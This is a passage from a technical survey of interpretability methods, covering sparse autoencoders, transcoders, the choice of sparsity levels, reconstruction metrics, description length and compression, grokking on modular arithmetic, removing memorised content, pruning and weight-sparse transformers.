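This lets them penalise L0 directly. Moving a threshold slightly doesn't change the loss on most tokens, so the loss on any one token usually can't be used to tell which way to move it. But the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly, and they estimate its slope from the tokens whose values lie very close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, their reconstructions were at least as good as TopK's at the same L0. However, researchers can control L0 only indirectly, through λ. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active latents with JumpReLU but got 452, and 41% of the latents had stopped activating altogether, compared with about 3% for TopK.

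Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the nested Russian dolls, learn to reconstruct a model's activations from nested sets of latents. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the latents come in a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, for example from the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000, and all 16,000. The early latents have to reconstruct the activations reasonably well without the later ones, which pushes them towards general features and leaves details to the rest. This is meant to stop general latents from splitting into narrow ones or failing to activate in cases that narrow ones cover. It helps, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that it doesn't guarantee the same latents in another training run or at another sparsity level.

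### Transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what is in an activation but not how the model computed it. Most layers of a language model contain an MLP block, a small network that takes input from the model's running activation (the residual stream) and adds its output back to it. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input through a sparse set of latents. Researchers can replace the block with the transcoder and follow the computation latent by latent.

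| Method | Reads | Reconstructs | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | The same activation | Finding what information is present at a point in the model |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP block | The output of that block | Finding what a block computes |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The inputs of all MLP blocks | The outputs of all MLP blocks | Tracing a computation from prompt to answer |
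| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or several models | All of those activations, from one shared set of latents | Following a feature through the layers, or comparing a model before and after further training |

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared transcoders with autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, in models of up to about 2 billion parameters. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used the description to judge which texts activated the latent. It scored 79.6% on transcoder latents and 75.8% on autoencoder latents from Gemma 2 2B. Replacing the MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction raised the original model's prediction loss by 0.5%, compared with 1.6% for the autoencoder's.

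Those figures are for skip transcoders, which have a linear connection from input to output that bypasses the latents. In the small model Pythia 160M, a transcoder without this connection still had latents that were easier to describe than the autoencoder's, but it did slightly more damage to the model's performance. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the linear connection, which has no labelled latents, and Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting it to future work. Their advice to switch to transcoders applies to MLP outputs. An autoencoder is still the more direct tool for finding out whether a concept is present in the residual stream.

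If a model refines the same feature over ten layers, separate transcoders may represent it with ten different latents. A cross-layer transcoder can do it with one, because a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction for layer 3, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃z₁ + D₂₃z₂ + D₃₃z₃

where z₁ is the list of latents reading from layer 1, and D₁₃ holds their effects on layer 3. A model with 36 layers needs 666 of these decoder matrices, which makes training expensive.

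In a cross-layer transcoder, an early latent can write to every later layer with little extra training penalty, so the transcoder may attribute a computation to an early layer when the model carries it out over several layers. In Zhuo and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 16 had about 14 active latents per token and the last layer had fewer than one, because latents from earlier layers were reconstructing much of the last layer's output.

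A shared latent in a crosscoder helps to reconstruct the activations of several layers or models, but those layers or models may not all use it in the same way.

### Choosing the layer, the text and the size

Researchers choose a layer by guessing where the interesting features are. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, hoping it would have many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. Templeton and colleagues used the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. MLP outputs can be harder to reconstruct in the middle layers than in the first few. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base the same number of latents, the unexplained variance was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19.

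The dictionary can only contain features that occur in its training text. The text also affects how many latents represent each subject. In a map of 16,384 latents from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, Hussein and colleagues found that many were about programming, which they attributed to the training data. The number of latents about code therefore partly reflects how much code the training text contained.

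A wider dictionary reconstructs activations better, but with diminishing returns. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of latents reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many latents, if the trend held that far beyond the sizes they tested. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error.

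Many of the added latents may be dead, meaning that they never activate. Of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, only about 12 million were alive. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the dictionary was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues trained dead latents to predict the error that the live ones left. This and a better choice of starting weights reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their largest dictionary. Without such measures, the share had reached 90% in some of their runs.

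L0 is the hardest setting to choose, because different tests favour different values. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tested L0 values from 10 to 160 active latents and found that individual latents became harder to describe as L0 increased. Gao and colleagues also found that simple descriptions based on word patterns worked less well at higher L0, but single latents became better at detecting known properties such as a text's language or sentiment. Neither trend held once L0 approached the number of dimensions in the layer, where many latents are active almost all the time.

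### Measuring the reconstruction

The usual measure is explained variance. It compares the reconstruction's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. It treats all variation alike, whether or not the model uses it, so a small error could remove something the model needs and a large one could be harmless.

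Loss recovered is meant to deal with this. The researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction, lets the model carry on, and measures how well it predicts the next token. The score compares the result with the much worse loss that follows from setting the activation to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose a model's normal loss is 2, and replacing a layer's activations with zeros raises it to 12. A reconstruction with a loss of 2.2 then recovers 98% of the loss. This percentage makes the reconstruction look nearly perfect because the comparison is with wiping out a whole layer, which does so much damage. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. They also estimated that a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute could predict text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction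 in place. By this measure, the reconstruction lost a good deal of what GPT-4 had learned.

Sparsity and reconstruction accuracy are weak evidence that the latents are the right ones. Gao and colleagues point out that an enormous dictionary could store a separate direction for practically every activation and reconstruct each with a single latent. We would learn nothing from such a dictionary, even though it would be as sparse and as accurate as possible. On the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the type of autoencoder with the best reconstructions did not learn the best latents.

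### When the dictionary underfits

A dictionary underfits when it has too few latents, or too few active at a time, to capture the structure in the activations. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that too low an L0 (the number of latents active at a time) can corrupt the latents that remain, so the dictionary may get some features wrong as well as leave others out.

To see why, suppose two features, A and B, are perpendicular. Out of eight inputs, two contain both features at strength 1, one contains only A, one contains only B, and four contain neither. The dictionary has two latents but can use only one per input. If the latents point along A and B, the dictionary loses one feature whenever both are present, and the squared errors add up to 2. If the second latent instead points halfway between A and B, the dictionary reconstructs the two mixed inputs perfectly and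 has a squared error of ½ on the input with only B, so the total falls to ½. Training will favor the second dictionary, even though one of its latents represents a blend of A and B. Someone who looked at the texts that activate this latent most strongly would find both features in them and might well label the latent "B".

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in larger artificial datasets, where they knew the true features. In one, an average of 11 out of 50 features were active in each input. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned all of them correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, but the trained dictionary had a lower squared error than the correct dictionary held to the same L0 (2.73 versus 4.88). Comparing reconstructions at a fixed L0, as most papers do, would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

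Latents also mix features that rarely occur together, with each latent picking up a negative amount of the other's feature. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature. Starting from the correct dictionary doesn't prevent this, because training moves away from it. Raising L0 later doesn't fully repair the damage, but starting with L0 too high and lowering it to the right value worked in one experiment.

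Nobody knows the true features of a real model, but the mixing can still be detected because latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure the average similarity between all pairs of decoder directions and look for the L0 below which it rises sharply. For dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this rise occurred just below an L0 of about 200. Probes limited to a few latents also performed best at an L0 of around 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, even for large models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used dictionaries are too sparse.

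They acknowledge that the method is better at ruling out L0 values that are far too low than at finding the best one. The similarity curve for one layer of Gemma was almost flat over a wide range. There may not be a single right value, since an L0 that is too low for some latents can be too high for others. Still, their result changes how one should read the finding that sparser dictionaries have latents that are easier to describe, because a blend of features that usually occur together can also have a good description.

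A dictionary can also miss features because they are rare. If a feature of strength a is present on a fraction p of tokens, a latent for it can reduce the average squared error by at most about p × a². A latent for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens can therefore reduce the error by only about a thousandth as much as one for an equally strong feature that occurs once in a thousand, and a dictionary with a limited number of latents will leave the rarer feature out. To find missing features, researchers can go through a list of things the model evidently knows, as Templeton and colleagues did with the boroughs of London, or look for concepts that a probe finds in the activations but no latent matches.

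Sparsity also works against features that are spread across many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers text in which a model reasons step by step, which often contains cue words like "wait". One direction can capture such a cue, while the reasoning itself may vary across many. Suppose the cue has strength 1 along one direction, and the reasoning has the same overall strength spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, at 0.1 each. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 subtracts 0.1 from every activation, which leaves the cue at 0.9 and reduces the reasoning to zero. A latent that separates reasoning from other text might then be a detector for "wait". This calculation is idealised, and if the 100 directions always occurred in the same proportions, one latent could represent them all.

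The reconstruction error contains whatever the latents miss. Some of it may come from features the dictionary lacks, but not all of it does. In the example with three directions, the error consisted of the missing halves of two features the dictionary had already found. Gao and colleagues found that their errors fitted a curve that levelled off above zero as the dictionaries grew. They suggest that part of the remaining error could be noise or some other structure that sparse directions describe poorly.

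Researchers can test whether the error affects a model's answer by keeping it as a separate item when they trace a computation. Zhuo and colleagues did this for 100 prompts. With their best dictionary, about 62% of the influence on the answer ran from the prompt through latents alone. The other 38% came in through the errors, which nobody could interpret and which might contain concepts that have no matching latent.

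### Repairs from 2026

Several recent methods try to allocate active latents better. Zhuo and colleagues pool the latents of all 36 layers and keep the 360 highest-scoring ones for each token, instead of ten per layer. This shifted active latents from the last layers to the middle ones. The average unexplained variance fell slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%, but the last nine layers got worse. *SoftSAE* (2026) lets the number of active latents vary with the input and adds a penalty only when the average exceeds a set limit. For image models, *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a penalty before the TopK step to reduce the number of candidate latents.

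Allowing more latents to be active can make rare ones less consistent across paraphrases, though. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether a latent that is active on a sentence stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK dictionaries of three widths on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with budgets of 32, 64 and 128 active latents. Raising the budget from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but the chance that a rare latent stayed active on the paraphrase fell from 65% to 50%. The width of the dictionary made almost no difference.

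The cause seems to be that, with a budget of 128 active latents, the 128th and 129th often had almost the same score, so a slight change in wording could swap them. In one case, a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content moved a rare latent from 128th place to 155th, making it inactive, although the evidence for it may have weakened only slightly.

Huang and colleagues first tried forcing apart the scores at the cutoff, but this quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents even less stable. Training on pairs of paraphrases then worked better. They added a penalty whenever a latent active on one sentence did not, on the other, score clearly above the latents just below the cutoff. On new sentences, this raised the survival rate of rare latents from 47% to 56%, with hardly any loss of accuracy. The same method raised the rate by less than two percentage points on Qwen2.5 1.5B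 and not at all on Gemma 2 9B, where far fewer latents scored near the cutoff.

These results don't contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, but they make it harder to choose L0. A latent that blends several features has more ways to stay active, so some of the stability at small budgets could come from the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn about. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the latents that drop out correspond to concepts a person would recognise. Even the latents they call "rare" were active on at least one activation in 200. They left rarer ones out of these averages because there were too few examples to measure them reliably, and a latent for a single bridge would probably be among those left out.

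## Whether removing redundant structure reveals deeper structure

Some people argue that when ten latents can stand in for hundreds of numbers, most of those numbers were redundant and the latents are the underlying structure. They make a similar argument about networks that still work after losing most of their weights. The argument assumes that redundancy hides regularity, that a shorter description has to exploit regularity, and that grasping regularity is part of understanding. If all three assumptions held, a compact dictionary or network would be evidence of understanding.

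People have long linked compression with intelligence. *Atomic Units of X* (2026) cites Marcus Hutter, who regards compression as closely related to general predictive ability, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who connects curiosity with finding new regularities. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) lists a 2023 talk by Ilya Sutskever among the discussions that popularised a more practical version of the idea, in which better prediction means a shorter code. An ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, so a token with probability ½ takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. Beckmann and Queloz point to networks that become simpler as they start to generalise, and think that anyone who sees language models as mere word statistics will struggle to explain this simplification.

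### What a short description proves

The premise about short descriptions follows almost entirely from counting. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, and the same limit applies to anything else one might describe. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of them can have a description of 90 bits or fewer. If someone fixes the description language in advance and then finds a description much shorter than the data, the data almost certainly contain a pattern.

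Minimum description length (MDL) turns this into a rule for choosing between models. The best model M of some data D is the one that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number it takes to describe the data to someone who already has the model. A lookup table gains nothing under this rule, as DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, point out, because the table is as long as the data it replaces.

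In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so 100 + 20 is 7. A table of all 12,769 possible sums takes about 87,000 bits, at 6.8 bits per answer, but the rule fits in a line of code. If someone changed 1% of the answers at random, the shortest description would be the rule plus a list of about 128 exceptions, or roughly 2,600 bits.

Leaving out the exceptions would make the description even shorter, but wrong about them. The second term matters because a lossy description, such as a catalogue that describes every photograph as grey, can be very short without exploiting any pattern.

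The premise about redundancy is weaker. In information theory, redundancy is itself a regularity. A text compresses well because it repeats itself, and the compressed file looks like noise, which makes the text's structure harder to see. The argument holds only if the removed material is clutter, meaning material that is unrelated to the pattern and obscures it. Networks do contain clutter, since their weights hold random information from initialization and training. But no general method can find it, because it is undecidable whether a piece of information is random. DeMoss and colleagues therefore treat a detail as removable if the loss on the training data barely changes without it. This is sensible, but it can mistake something the model needs only for an unusual input for clutter.

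Most people would agree that understanding a subject includes grasping regularities, but the regularities have to be about that subject, and the system itself has to grasp them. A compression program can shrink an article about the Golden Gate Bridge without any knowledge of bridges, because English spelling is repetitive. Understanding also includes facts that no rule supplies. People have to remember that the bridge opened in 1937, much as the description of the altered addition table has to list its exceptions.

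### How much a sparse dictionary saves

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) apply minimum description length (MDL) to sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression*. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who has a copy of the decoder. For each token, the sender lists the active latents and their values, and the friend uses the decoder to rebuild the activation.

Suppose an activation has 100 values at 8 bits each, or 800 bits, and 10 active latents from a dictionary of 1,000 describe it. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 latents from 1,000, so identifying the active ones takes about 78 bits. Storing their values at 8 bits each takes another 80, for a total of 158 bits, about a fifth of the original.

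But the friend now has only the reconstruction. The sender must also transmit the error so that the friend can recover the activation to its original precision. Halving the spread of a set of numbers saves one bit per number. If the dictionary explains 90% of the variance, the error has about a third of the original spread, which saves only about 1.7 of the 8 bits per number. The totals below assume that the error is bell-shaped and evenly spread over the 100 values.

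| Variance explained | Bits for the latents | Bits for the error | Total, against 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 158 | 724 | 882 |
| 90% | 158 | 634 | 792 |
| 99% | 158 | 468 | 626 |

The dictionary has to explain about 89% of the variance before it saves any bits. If the friend doesn't need full precision, then 8 bits per value was more than necessary to begin with. For 100 independent, normally distributed values, an ideal code that may also lose 10% of the variance needs only about 166 bits, hardly more than the 158 for the latents.

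The decoder's 1,000 directions, with 100 entries each, add another 800,000 bits at the same precision. If the error took no bits to encode, the dictionary would save that many bits after about 1,250 activations. With 90% of the variance explained and the error's bits included, it would take nearly 100,000. Dictionaries train on millions or billions of activations, so the decoder adds few bits per activation, but each direction also has to save the 800 bits needed to describe it. A latent for a concept that occurs five times in the data would have to save an average of 160 bits per occurrence. MDL would usually leave it out, even if the model understood the concept perfectly well.

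Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that encoding the latents takes at most about L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits per token, where L0 is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits per value and D is the number of latents in the dictionary. For a public GPT-2 dictionary with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this gives 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the 768 dense values. They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair because the dictionary explains only 93% of the variance, but "slightly" is an understatement, since including the bits needed to encode the error, as in the table, brings the total to about 5,300, only around 1% fewer than the dense values require.

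They also consider a dictionary so wide that every possible text of 128 tokens has its own latent, and say it would require 13,993 bits. This looks like a mistake, because their formula gives about 2,006. The corrected figure is still higher than 1,405, so it still supports their conclusion that a dictionary can be too sparse as well as too dense.

An experiment on handwritten digits supports this. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error but different widths and levels of sparsity. The sparsest had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest had small fragments or patterns spread over the image. The shortest description came from an autoencoder with intermediate sparsity, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

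MDL can also count against splitting a concept into more latents. Suppose two independent features, A and B, are each present half the time. With one latent per feature, an average of one latent is active, and specifying which are on takes two bits. A dictionary could instead have separate latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". A sparsity penalty favours this dictionary because an average of only 0.75 latents are active, but specifying which are on takes 2.4 bits if each latent is coded separately. If A and B nearly always occurred together, a latent for "both" would save bits.

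Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a person can understand each latent separately and then combine the explanations, since they don't claim that a short description is automatically readable. With 25,000 latents there are over 300 million pairs, so nobody could work through the interactions. This requirement comes from the needs of human readers, and a network might well compute with compact combinations that can't be understood one latent at a time.

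### Networks that replace memorised answers with a rule

A network's activations could have a short description even if the network had memorised everything. Grokking, the abrupt change from memorising to generalising, is the best place to look for evidence that a network itself has a compact rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse engineered small transformers that had learned modular addition.

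These networks turn addition into rotation. Each number a becomes an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, if the modulus is 113. The network combines the sines and cosines of the two angles using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With k = 1, the answers on either side of the correct one score 0.998 of the maximum, so one frequency barely separates them. Several frequencies together do better, because a wrong answer that scores well at one tends to score badly at another. The networks used between three and eight, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by inspecting the weights and activations and by removing particular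 frequencies.

They then followed the algorithm through training and found three phases, which they call memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The rotation circuit grew gradually while the network still appeared only to be memorising. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the general algorithm existed before the jump in test performance, but noise from the memorised answers obscured it. So redundancy did hide regularity here, if "redundancy" means the memorised answers. But removing those answers did not produce the rule, and removing them before the circuit formed would have revealed no rule.

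DeMoss and colleagues measured the complexity of whole networks during grokking. They trained transformers with one or two layers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the possible equations. To estimate complexity, they rounded the weights and simplified the weight matrices as much as they could without changing the loss by more than a set limit, then compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. Without the simplification, the file size hardly changed during training because it mostly reflected noise in the weights.

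Averaged over six runs, the estimated complexity rose as the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation, the penalties and noise that discourage complicated solutions, memorised the training data, stayed complex and never generalised. This is good evidence that simplicity and generalisation occur together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other, because the training method DeMoss and colleagues designed directly penalises a measure of complexity. Whether the rise and fall is visible also depends on how complexity is measured. With rounding alone, it wasn't visible for addition and subtraction in networks with ordinary weight decay.

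The formula that DeMoss and colleagues use bounds the error on new examples by the training error plus a term that grows with the network's description length. With about 2,550 training equations, it can guarantee something about the error rate only if the compressed network takes up less than a kilobyte. None of their networks compressed to that size, so the formula guaranteed nothing about the error rate, even for networks that got every new sum right.

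Later work has repeated the finding and improved the theory. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that several measures of complexity drop together as networks generalise on modular arithmetic, though it says only that the delay "may correspond" to a long period of complex memorisation. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) derives a bound for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. The bound uses a network's description length relative to the training algorithm, which is limited by the extra bits a learner needs when it predicts each example from the earlier ones. A network with many weights can therefore count as simple if training reaches those weights predictably. Bounds of this type concern average error on data like the training data, so they don't guarantee anything about a particular rare concept.

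### Simple in which language?

Modular multiplication shows how much the apparent simplicity of an algorithm depends on the terms used to describe it. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on multiplication used all the frequencies about equally, unlike those trained on addition. Multiplication therefore seemed to need a messier algorithm.

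*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the messy results to the choice of frequencies, which were the natural ones for addition. When the modulus is prime, every number except zero is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers relabelled each number by its exponent and computed frequencies on those labels, the network's embedding became sparse and its neurons fell into clear groups. The network was multiplying numbers by adding their exponents.

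The regularity was already in the network, and researchers found it by using a better description, without removing anything. A dense result can therefore mean that the researcher is describing the network in the wrong language. But a sufficiently flexible language can make almost anything look short, even when there is no deeper structure, so it matters that researchers fix the language before collecting the data.

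Networks can solve the same task with different numbers of components. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reviews earlier studies of modular addition, which found that simple one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency (about half the modulus in number), while transformers used far fewer. Changing the training settings could also produce a different mechanism. All these networks can add, so the number of components in a solution is a poor measure of how well a network grasps addition.

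### Removing what a language model has memorised

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried the removal directly on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose training text is public. They sorted parts of its weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Directions that many inputs depend on have high curvature on average, while a direction that matters for one memorised passage looks almost flat, because moving along it doesn't affect the loss on most other text.

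The researchers estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens and removed the components with the lowest curvature from three of the later layers. Before the edit, the model recited word for word nearly all the memorised training passages in the test. Afterwards, it recited 3.4% of them, and 16.1% of a separate set of famous quotations. Its perplexity on ordinary text, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

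| Kind of task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The logical reasoning scores fit the argument well, and some improved, but the losses in arithmetic and factual recall don't fit it. In one word problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. The reasoning was the same as before the edit except for the final sum.

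Accuracy fell most on rare facts. Merullo and colleagues compared 26 kinds of facts, roughly ordered by how often the two things in each fact occur together in text. Accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model. No rule connects a company's name to its chief executive's, so a model can know such facts only by storing them.

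The strongest support for the argument comes from a second experiment, in which Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. The classifier could learn these labels only by memorising them. After flat components were removed, it gave the false label to 3.5% of these images, down from 82%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The memorised labels interfered with correct classification because they were false, whereas the rare facts that the language model lost were mostly true.

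Merullo and colleagues also say that the flat directions they removed might contain precise, sophisticated mechanisms for tasks such as arithmetic, and not only memorised content. The edit separates structure by how widely the model uses it, not by how deep it is.

### What ordinary pruning loses

Pruning sets some of a trained network's weights to zero, usually those that seem to matter least, mainly to save memory and computation. Image classifiers can lose a large share of their weights with little effect on average accuracy. But in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues found that the small drop in accuracy disproportionately affected unusual images and rarer parts of the data. Two networks with nearly the same overall accuracy could differ considerably on this small subset.

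When weights are removed from a language model, factual recall deteriorates first. Jin and colleagues reported in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) that removing more than 30% of the weights significantly reduced a model's ability to recall facts from training. The ability to use information in the prompt, including learning a pattern from examples there, largely survived the removal of 60% to 70%. Those models are old now, but Merullo and colleagues found the same contrast in 2025 with a different method. Their edited model still did well when it could look up the answer.

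Pruning can cause another kind of damage in recent reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) pruned DeepSeek-R1 distillations and OpenThinker3 and tested them on mathematics and programming. The pruned models often repeated themselves and failed to commit to a final answer, sometimes after they had already reached the correct one. The tests counted a response as correct only if it committed to an answer, so a low score could mean that a model had lost its ability to stop rather than its ability to reason.

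Pruning doesn't necessarily make a network easier to understand. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, pruned vision transformers, which are image models, and found circuits with about 2.5 times fewer connections, but the meanings of their parts were not systematically clearer. We would expect this if training had already spread each concept across many weights, because deleting some of them would leave the concept spread across the rest.

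### Training a network to be sparse

Researchers can instead make a network sparse from the start, so that it has to learn with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

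The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well with every other component frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code about equally well. Disabling only the circuit made performance collapse, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

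The smallest example is a circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which copies information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to select the matching closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have only 41 connections in total, including those the task doesn't use.

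Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also caused errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. The long lists caused similar errors in comparable dense models. The compact circuit revealed a rule based on the density of brackets, which is shallower than the understanding of nesting that someone might have inferred from the model's usual answers alone.

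For a fixed model size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they haven't managed to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think this kind of training is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. They examined three circuits by hand, and chose those because they looked simple. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

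Several follow-ups in 2026 support the claim that sparse training makes a model's parts easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that about 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models had explanations that held up under testing, compared with about 1% in a dense model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used children's stories instead of code, with prompts such as one about a hungry boy looking for food. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the model's behaviour, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

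The circuits found in sparse models may be specific to one phrasing of a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the sparse models Gao and colleagues released still used largely different circuits for different templates of the same task. If circuits change with the phrasing, a circuit found for a single phrasing is weak evidence of a general concept.

In a February 2026 post, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori replicated the main results but argued that the circuits don't match the sparse models' true computations. This could happen because the search rewards a small circuit that gives the right answers while everything else stays frozen, and the intact model might reach those answers in a different way. Gao and colleagues say that freezing components at their averages is an imperfect test. But they also used the bracket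 circuit to predict errors in the intact model, which would be less likely to work if the circuit didn't reflect how the model computes its answers.

### From the sparse model to the dense one

A circuit in a sparse model may not exist in a dense one, even if both give the same answers, because training the sparse model ruled out solutions that rely on many small connections. Gao and colleagues hope that the two kinds of model share patterns. The long-list errors are some evidence for this, but two mechanisms can fail on the same inputs for different reasons.

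Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They then changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model has a direction that affects the choice, but not that it computes the choice in the same steps as the sparse model. Training had also pushed the sparse models to match the dense one, so some correspondence was bound to appear.

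Researchers would prefer to find the sparse network inside the dense one. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses interference weights, which are connections between features that arise only because the features share a limited number of dimensions. These connections either make no difference or do harm. If researchers could accurately distinguish them from weak connections that matter occasionally, they could remove them and perhaps recover the circuits the model really uses. This proposal is the clearest modern form of the idea that redundancy hides regularity.

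Favouring short descriptions can also leave out steps that the model does take, as can happen with cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* confirmed this on a toy model whose true circuit the researchers knew. Where the model computed B from A and then C from B, the transcoder could describe C as computed directly from A. That description predicted the same behaviour but hid B, which may be the step that matters for a claim about understanding.

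### Telling simplification from underfitting

A model can underfit, as a dictionary can. Underfitting can look like useful simplification because both leave a smaller model that has lost some details. Training error, held-out error (error on new examples from the same source) and error on rare cases can usually distinguish the two.

| What happened | Training error | Held-out error | Error on rare cases |
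|---|---|---|---|
| The model dropped noise or memorised answers and kept the rule | Unchanged, or higher only on mislabelled examples | Lower or unchanged | No higher |
| The model underfits generally | Higher | Higher | Usually higher |
| The model lost rare knowledge | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Much higher |

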